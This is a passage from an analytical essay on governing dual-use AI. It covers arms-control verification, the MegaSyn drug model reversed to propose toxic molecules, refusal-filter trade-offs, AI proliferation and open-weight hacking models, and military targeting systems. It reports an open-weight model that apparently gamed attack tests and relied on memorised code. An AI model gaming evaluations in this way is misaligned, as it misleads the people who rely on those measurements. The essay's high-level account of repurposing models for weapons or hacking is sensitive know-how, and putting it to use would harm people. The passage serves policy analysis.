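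States had mixed results in controlling niche technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. They reached agreements on chemical, early biological and nuclear weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. The nuclear case fits the theory best. Because enriched uranium serves both reactors and bombs, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. States let them in because inspectors touring an enrichment plant learn very little about an army's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage, but they also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

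States agreed on almost nothing in the dead zone, which contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as support for their argument because it has serious verification problems.

That is a fair reading, but a theory that can accommodate its only counterexample is hard to refute. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, finds the theory useful here but points out that ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, also contributed to the failure of the talks on verifying the convention. It is also doubtful that any government much wanted to limit motor vehicles. Five episodes are a small sample, and some of them do not show technology defeating an agreement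 that states badly wanted.

#### Missiles and anti-satellite weapons

The stronger evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but a 1962 estimate found that the civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both programmes. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

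By the end of the decade the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Missiles went into hardened silos, while space rockets became larger and kept using liquid fuel and well-known launch sites full of support equipment. In 1971 American analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s.

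Other things had changed as well. The Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear forces, both sides remembered the Cuban missile crisis, and reconnaissance satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American analysts attributed their new confidence to differences between the rockets themselves. The missile case alone is not enough to determine how much each cause mattered.

Harmful uses of space technology became harder to separate from beneficial ones over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American officials thought the Soviets would find it very hard to hide a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs without providing for inspections. During the 1970s satellites became part of ordinary military operations and commercial life, and spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When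 the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Further talks failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose too much about American space systems.

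The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and agreed on elaborate missile inspections in 1987, as another round of anti-satellite talks began. Bad relations therefore cannot fully explain why the anti-satellite talks made less progress, though the two governments may have cared more about missiles.

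### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look like its civilian counterpart, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code, so an inspector would need access to the system's inner workings. They also expect armed forces and companies to build AI into so many other products that inspecting one system could expose many others. They think these problems will defeat international controls on military AI even after its uses are well understood. They made the same argument two years later in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues.

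AI scores badly on the four attributes. A model is a file, so its physical form doesn't reveal its purpose. Military and civilian models often share a development pathway. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, defence contractors have teamed up with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta to put advanced models into military tools. The same data centre can serve a hospital and an air force. Converting a model from civilian to military use may take no longer than writing new instructions.

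The disclosure problem looks just as bad. In Daley's example, a foreign monitor checks how a state uses a large cluster of AI chips. Many proposals for controlling AI start with chips because such clusters are visible, but a single cluster may run commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes side by side. The monitor could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how its leading laboratory organises its work. Daley's remedy is "filterability", monitoring that uses technical means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what information leaves the site. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

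However, the data behind the theory include nothing much like AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, enabling technologies, support systems and means of production because none of these is itself a weapon or weapon platform. Their appendix gives quick ratings for twelve of the omitted technologies. It rates ten of them, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No international agreement has limited any of the ten, so including them would have made the theory look more successful. Vaynman and Volpe do not count them as support, reasoning that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies and that competition in them can leave both sides better off.

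That caution applies to AI too. If AI resembles electricity, states may fail to limit it simply because they do not want to, and their failure would not be evidence about verification. The claim about AI therefore extrapolates from drones, satellites and cyber weapons to something broader than any of them. The 29 episodes do not establish the claim, though it may well be right.

The appendix describes one attempt to police general-purpose machinery. After the First World War the victors restricted arms production in Germany and sent inspectors to its factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to distinguish ordinary machines from those built specially for war work, but many machines did both jobs, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The Germans also argued that they needed their factories to pay reparations. Disclosure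 was hardly an obstacle because the inspectors had the backing of victorious armies, yet they still struggled to tell the uses apart.

#### Coding the weapon or the software

Vaynman and Volpe rate cyber weapons, which are one application of information technology, rather than the technology as a whole. If they also rated AI by application, it would fall into several cells. AI-guided artillery would belong with other artillery, which is easy to recognise, and AI-piloted drones would belong with other modern drones in the dead zone.

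The AI inside a gun is much harder for states to limit than the gun itself, because the software is invisible from outside. According to Help Net Security, the Soviet Union had two missiles with identical first stages in the 1980s, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell such missiles apart by measuring physical objects, but they have no comparable way to measure what a trained model will do.

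CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University, proposes inspecting mechanical systems such as military drones to find out whether they contain any AI and whether that AI could control regulated functions. If inspectors could show that nothing capable of running AI had any influence over the trigger, they would not need to know the details of the model. The proposal would suit a rule against autonomous firing much better than a rule about how well software recommends targets. It would also have to address the risk that the owner could quickly convert the system by installing new software after the inspectors left.

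States could also deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for telling the two apart, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to rich markets. Missile silos suggest that such markers can work, but silos also protected missiles from attack, which gave their owners a selfish reason to keep using them. A watermark offers no such benefit to an army that wants to cheat. Distinct hardware would be a more reliable marker if armed forces needed it anyway.

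### Limiting conduct instead of capability

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what others do with them but not whether others possess them. Observers could then look for the effects of an action instead of searching laboratories. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took roughly this approach. It restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons in battle, which an enemy would almost certainly notice, but did not restrict their production.

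Criminal law already treats AI in this way. Extortion is illegal whether a person or a program writes the ransom note, and the police do not have to decide whether the program is a weapon. But, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a minor intrusion into a government network, but it would help little against a cyberattack that disabled a country's defences, or against a pathogen.

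Some rules about conduct are also rules about capability. Outsiders can see a breach of a ban on striking hospitals, but not a breach of a ban on strikes made without a human decision, because the crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. To enforce the second ban, states would still have to inspect software.

### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

The drug-discovery experiment mentioned earlier shows how closely harmful and beneficial uses can be linked. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, published it with two colleagues in 2022. Their program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict how each would act in the body. Normally a molecule gains points for a useful predicted effect and loses them for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring so that a molecule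 gained points for predicted toxicity too.

In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 candidate molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included known chemical weapons, which were not in the AI's training data, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the work needed only a little programming, openly available data and a 2015 Mac. A limit on large-scale computing power would not have prevented it.

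Nobody could have prevented this by deleting the program's knowledge of poisons without also removing its ability to steer drug designs away from toxicity. Better toxicity predictions make the program more useful for designing both safe drugs and poisons. A medicine and a poison can even act on the same target in the body. Urbina told Scientific American that the company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target as a nerve agent. Such medicines can help treat Alzheimer's disease.

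Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make them. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions would be false positives. An attacker would also have to produce the substance, survive handling it and deliver it to victims. An attacker who only wanted something lethal could have started from known agents, so new candidates would not remove the main obstacles.

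Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that ideas that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice in past weapons programmes. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology would readily help someone build a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating hazardous candidates rapidly could still speed up the process. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, says the danger lies in how easily the model can be redirected, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. That seems right for the second premise. The experiment is strong evidence that the capability is shared, but it shows little about how much harm would follow.

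Controlling access to a drug-discovery model might still separate harmful uses from beneficial ones. Ekins told Scientific American that a company could offer such a model through an interface that produced only molecules with low predicted toxicity. The model's ability to predict toxicity would be unchanged, but customers could not reverse the score to search for poisons. Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, list this among ten recommendations, along with waiting lists for access, more ethics training and keeping a person involved. But similar software is freely available, so a controlled interface stops only those who depend on it. Governments can also act at a later stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies to a weapon however its maker found the molecule. It also provides for inspections of industry, which chemical companies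 lobbied to restrict to protect their trade secrets.

### What a filter costs

Companies that run general models on their own servers try to separate harmful uses from beneficial ones by refusing harmful requests, but their filters can also block legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter stops 95 of the malicious ones but wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest. The filter would refuse about 100,000 legitimate requests.

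Even with these low error rates, the filter would refuse about 100,000 legitimate requests (1 per cent of 9,999,900), more than 1,000 for each malicious request it stopped. Five malicious requests would still get through.

On these figures, the filter does more good than harm only if stopping a malicious request prevents, on average, over 1,050 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal causes. That is easy to believe when the request would really help someone release a pathogen, but much harder when the request is for help with a fake product review.

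Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. A developer can reduce those odds by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. An honest user is more likely than an attacker to give up after the first refusal.

A filter's wrongful refusals would fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as toxicologists, vaccine researchers, emergency planners and engineers who look for security flaws in their own company's software. Many of them work on defences against the harm the filter is meant to prevent, so refusing their requests can reduce safety as well as inconvenience them.

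A developer can reduce these losses by checking users' credentials and giving approved ones fuller access. But this puts the burden on people who have trouble proving who they are, such as independent researchers or scientists at little-known laboratories in poor countries. Small and medium-sized firms also told Boulanin and colleagues that they felt much less equipped than the large AI companies to deal with dual-use concerns. A law requiring every developer to vet its customers could therefore strengthen the largest companies. In his slides, Ekins asks whether restrictions on AI might become part of a wider attack on science.

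#### Separating one use at a time

Part of the difficulty of separating harmful uses of AI from beneficial ones comes from trying to separate them all at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a ban on all military applications of AI as probably infeasible because AI has so many civilian uses. A narrower ban does not face the same objection. Nuclear technology as a whole cannot be separated into harmful and beneficial uses either, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits most of its members from building nuclear weapons while letting them enrich uranium under inspection.

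Suppose the developer in the made-up example takes the same approach and applies the filter only to 50,000 requests about dangerous chemistry and biology, which include 80 of the 100 malicious ones. With the same error rates, the filter stops 76 of them and wrongly refuses about 500 legitimate requests. Compared with the general filter, it stops 19 fewer malicious requests and wrongly refuses about 99,500 fewer legitimate ones. The real reduction in wrongful refusals would probably be smaller, because legitimate and malicious requests are harder to tell apart in a sensitive field. But even if the filter wrongly refused 10 per cent of the legitimate requests there, the total would be about 5,000.

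Harmful uses are easiest to separate from beneficial ones when the misuse has a recognisable subject and few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. Detailed help with making a nerve agent meets both conditions fairly well. Fraud meets neither, since a deceptive email to an accounts department may look exactly like an honest one. Military targeting can also resemble civilian work. A request to rank buildings by importance might come from an air force, an insurer or a flood-relief agency, and the developer cannot tell the purpose from the text, so it has to know who the customer is.

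## Whether AI can be kept from spreading

A developer can check who its customers are only while it controls the model. Once someone else has copied the weights or trained an equally capable model, the developer's rules no longer bind that person. The argument's third premise is that AI capabilities will spread in this way.

People use the word "containment" for three tasks. The American diplomat George Kennan gave the word its Cold War meaning in 1947, when he urged the United States to hold back Soviet expansion. Restricting chip sales to keep China behind is containment in Kennan's sense, because the target is a rival state. Engineers also speak of containing an AI system when they run it in a test environment cut off from other computers. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, uses the word for limiting the spread and effects of a technology,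 whoever holds it.

Succeeding at one of these tasks may not help with the others. In 2026 Anthropic tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the tests ran in isolated environments, not on live systems. Anyone could download the same model at the time. The rest of this section is about containment in Suleyman's sense.

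### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman set out his case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. In an extract published by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page*, he sets a demanding standard for containment, requiring that people be able to shut a technology down altogether if necessary, even once it is in use. He argues that inventors soon lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

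The refrigerator also shows that governments can sometimes remove a technology's harm and keep its benefit. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out CFCs, manufacturers switched to other chemicals, and people kept their refrigerators. This would count as containment if the word meant limiting harm, but it falls well short of being able to shut a technology down.

Suleyman's historical claim is that useful technologies become cheaper and spread, whatever anyone does to stop them. He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that did so, and treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He then gives four reasons why AI, along with synthetic biology, should be harder to hold than its predecessors:

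- *Asymmetry.* A few people with a laptop or a small laboratory could do damage that once required an army or a large industry.
- *Rapid evolution.* The technology improves faster than institutions can adapt to it.
- *Many uses.* A general tool has users everywhere, and all of them have a reason to resist limits.
- *Autonomy.* AI systems increasingly act without a person directing each step, and Suleyman expects them to carry out their own research.

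AI's many uses and rapid evolution make it hard to stop from spreading, while its asymmetry and autonomy mostly make its spread more dangerous.

He proposes ten steps towards containment. The first three are safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, audits to check that safety measures work, and export controls to gain time by slowing development. He also wants critics to help build the technology, companies to pursue more than profit, and governments to develop AI themselves and negotiate treaties. The last three steps are a culture of caution among researchers, a popular movement, and coherence, meaning that the other nine steps should reinforce one another.

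The book's first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". The titles need not contradict each other, because the first can be a forecast of what will happen if institutions stay as they are, and the second a statement of what safety would require. But the need for containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it.

In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs find about three-quarters of Suleyman's book compelling on why containment is not possible, but they consider its remedies naive. They think professional historians would call its wave metaphor simplistic. They also argue against comparing an international safety programme to Apollo, citing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Apollo was a daunting engineering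 problem, whereas the parties to an international safety programme would disagree about what the problem is. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any existing or conceivable body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide, and they suspect Suleyman of the "pessimism aversion", or motivated optimism, that he criticises in others. Their objection is strong against a single grand programme but weaker against a step such as auditing, which one government can require of the companies in its jurisdiction.

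Two reviews of Suleyman's book in American military publications disagree about how serious the problem is. Worley, an Air Force captain, thinks Suleyman overstates the threat by concentrating on worst cases and neglecting the chance that societies will adapt gradually. He calls most of the book's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), an Army scientist and an Army colonel, say that Suleyman is "spot on" about the problem but wrong to rely on the nation-state. If almost anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no state can contain them alone, so states would have to give up some sovereignty and cooperate. That seems right, but cooperation would also be difficult, because the governments that would have to cooperate are the ones that fear falling behind.

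### Three attempts to hold a technology back

Suleyman's list of 24 general-purpose technologies is weaker evidence than it looks. Technologies are called "general-purpose" because they have spread through the economy, so the list is unlikely to include any that were held back. Nobody seriously tried to contain most of the technologies on it. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writes that the need to limit the spread of dangerous technologies in peacetime has been widely recognised only since 1945, with a few earlier exceptions.

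The list also counts a long delay as a failure. Worley mentions the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing in Arabic script, which Suleyman uses as an example of failed containment. The first Ottoman Turkish press using the script opened in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians dispute how much of the delay a ban caused, but even a tenth of that delay would be valuable to anyone trying to contain AI.

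Nuclear weapons have spread to nine states in eight decades, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The first attempt at control, the United States' Baruch Plan of 1946, proposed international control of atomic energy, but it failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the monitoring and sanctions involved. Later agreements did better because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large and conspicuous plant. Nuclear-armed allies also promised to protect some states that did not have the bomb. Even so, Trager notes a debate over whether the non-proliferation regime, by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo weapons, has helped some of them build bombs.

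Spies gave the Soviet Union the American plutonium bomb design, but it still needed reactors and a separation plant to produce the plutonium before it could test a copy in 1949. A spy who steals an AI model's weights, by contrast, has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

Tokugawa Japan kept its guns, although it is a popular example of a society that gave up a weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country in the early seventeenth century, they licensed gunmakers and restricted foreign trade, and military firearms changed little for the next two centuries. But farmers still kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, and lords kept stocks in their castles. The shoguns could let the weapon stagnate because they had authority over nearly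 everyone who might use it and faced no serious foreign enemy. American warships arrived in 1853, bringing a serious foreign threat, and Japan rearmed within a generation.

With recombinant DNA, scientists restrained themselves. In 1974 biologists who had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

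The precautions agreed at Asilomar kept organisms in the laboratory, but nobody there tried to keep the method from spreading. By 1978 researchers working with the company Genentech had bacteria making human insulin. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme even though it had signed the convention banning such weapons. Scientists could limit accidents among people who wanted to avoid them, which is much easier than denying a technique to people who want to misuse it.

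AI development today meets some of the conditions that made these limits work. Training the strongest models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to find than software, though much more widely used than enriched uranium. As with gene splicing in 1975, only a few laboratories lead the field. But the biologists depended heavily on one public funder and gave up little by waiting, whereas AI companies answer to investors and lose customers to rivals that do not wait. No government has the shoguns' authority over every user or their freedom from foreign competition.

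Trager's conclusion is less bleak than Suleyman's first chapter. Writing about autonomous weapons, he accepts that their software spreads easily by copying, but thinks governments able to punish offenders could still greatly reduce its spread. They would have to act early, because he expects the technology to spread widely if one powerful state lets it out, and taking it back would be much harder than withholding it.

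### How AI spreads

AI methods spread mostly through publication. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every major developer has since built on it. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, but people who know those methods take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

A finished model spreads when its developer releases the weights or somebody steals them. A rival without the weights can still imitate the model through distillation, in which it asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The owner can close suspicious accounts, but any customer who receives answers can use them for training.

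Observers disagree about how much distillation explains the success of Chinese models. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, from two American models. They had not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made this way only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, and cites the cyber capabilities of GLM 5.1. Distillation may help a developer stay close to the leading models, but a developer that has caught up has no better model to copy.

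AI spreads even when nobody leaks or releases anything, because the same performance takes less hardware and costs less each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year.

Open-weight models are also cheap to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares prices. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $0.28. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 was smaller, at $15.17 against $6.12. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the cost of running an open model on one's own machines may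 differ.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by asking how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January and 60 in May, when an open model reaches 50. The open model is then four months behind, however hard the last ten points were to gain. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) warns against mistaking this lag for the distance to the best model. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model scored 60.

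In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points, on its general index since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so open models were not steadily closing the gap in general capability.

Open models seem to have gained ground in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack unaided, it was almost seven months behind. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a model released four months before it, but similar in overall ability to one released six months before it.

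Such estimates can be too high or too low. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can tune their models for a public test but not for one they have never seen. If this correction applied to Epoch's general figure, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight.

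#### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws by itself, and restricted access to selected defenders because it expected others to catch up. AISI measured one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

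By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Kumari reports that in the Anthropic team's tests, on a benchmark built from flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily account for a difference that small. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in August, so on this test the lag behind Mythos Preview was between four and five months.

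Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 has not caught up in every area. In October Epoch put it six to seven months behind on an index of several cyber tests. Counted from its release, that makes it about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model completed three of 13 attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined, so its score may overstate its skill at finding unfamiliar flaws, though closed models also draw on memorised code.

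Anthropic sells restricted access to its models, so it has an interest in presenting open release as dangerous. It also has a commercial reason not to admit that a cheaper rival has caught up. On the evidence so far, an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview on one demanding test but probably trails it overall.

### What a few months are worth

A delay between a closed model and its open equivalent helps defenders only if they use the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them and filtering out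 false alarms. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found in critical software by all the defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access.

Finding a flaw protects no one until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws that attackers will later be able to find, makers fix 90 per cent of those in time, and 70 per cent of computers install the fixes. The delay would then close only about half of the openings (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). Browsers update themselves, so Mozilla's users do much better. The owners of old hospital equipment or factory controllers may do much worse, and a few months' delay could give them almost no protection.

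Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do it unaided for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. In late October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The months before an open model catches up are therefore best spent speeding up updates as well as finding flaws.

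Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Two weeks is long enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but few large organisations could update all their systems in that time. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its users or ban them.

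### The case for open release

Supporters of open release reject the assumption that slower spread is better. AISI itself lists the benefits of open weights. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone and adapt it to its own work. The supplier cannot change the model or take it away. Outside researchers can examine the weights, which is necessary for some kinds of safety research.

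Z.ai makes a similar case about security, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools and that a few companies with closed models should not control them, Baptista and Chen reported. Restricted access does favour defenders whom the model's developer already knows. Large firms with important products are likely to get access early, while a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies rely on may have to wait.

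A more fundamental argument for spreading AI concerns power. If a lead in AI could bring dominance, spreading the technology would be a safeguard, since a state or company cannot dominate others with something they also have. Open release would also help against a state that keeps a model secret and hoards the flaws it finds, because others could find and fix the same flaws.

It is less clear how much power open release takes from the leaders. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights fill 640 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users will have to rent servers. Computing power therefore remains very unequal even when everyone has the same model, and whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies.

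The case against open release is strongest where a single user can do great harm and defenders cannot respond quickly. In August 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with the makers of such models, but the warning has some force because a single attacker needs only one unpatched system. This risk is a reason to withhold particular capabilities for a time, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model that translates or writes software about as well as others already available.

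A developer could release a model's weights only after defenders had used it for several months. Most of the benefits of release would remain, since a model does not wear out, but the delay would put the developer at a competitive disadvantage. The top-ranked model is replaced about every seven weeks, so weights held back for five months would be well out of date when released. Companies that compete by releasing open models are unlikely to wait unless their rivals must wait too.

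## How armed forces use AI

An army that has bought, downloaded or built a model still has to decide which parts of a soldier's work to give it. Most of the legal and moral argument about military AI concerns how much of that work is left to people, and the uses can be ranked by the same measure.

| What the software does | What a person still does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts and summarises data | Interprets the data, chooses the targets, orders the attack | Language models reading intelligence reports |
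| Recommends targets | Accepts or rejects each recommendation, orders the attack | Israel's systems in Gaza |
| Guides a munition to a chosen target | Chooses the target and launches | Ukrainian drones that steer themselves at the end of their flight |
| Selects and attacks targets | Switches the weapon on and decides where and how long it operates | Air defences in automatic mode |

Only the weapons in the bottom row are autonomous. The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how it looks or what software it runs. Anews, a Turkish news site, explains that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about targets to its operator, while some autonomous weapons use no AI. The small attack drones that pilots in Ukraine steer by video until impact look futuristic, but they don't select their own targets. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which dates from the 1970s, was a torpedo in a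 capsule moored to the sea floor. It released the torpedo without human approval when it detected the sound of a submarine, using a mechanism that nobody would call AI. Ordinary landmines work on the same principle, though the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes mines.

AI widens the range of targets an autonomous weapon can search for. A mine reacts to weight, magnetism or noise, but a weapon with a camera and a trained model can search for a type of truck or for people. The person who switches on such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where.

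### Analysing data: Maven and Claude

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. The system has since grown into the targeting platform that US forces used against Iran in 2026. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that, with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

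Maven was fast but less accurate than the corps's human analysts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the analysts identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are too old to describe the present system, but they show why an army might want to use the software to search and have a person check what it finds.

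Armed forces began using language models for this work later. The best-documented case is the use of Claude in the Iran campaign. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems, and that the Pentagon kept using it to support the bombing after announcing that it would drop the model. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says US forces reportedly also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The reports establish fairly well that Claude was used in these operations, but not how much any decision depended on it. That matters because a model that summarises reports for a planner has a very different role from one that ranks the buildings to be bombed.

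### Recommending targets: Israel in Gaza

In November 2023 the Israeli army publicly described an AI system called Habsora, or the Gospel, that helped it produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

The main dispute concerns a second system, Lavender. *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system rated the people of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. They also said that a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was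 a man, even though a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some said that the army had been willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

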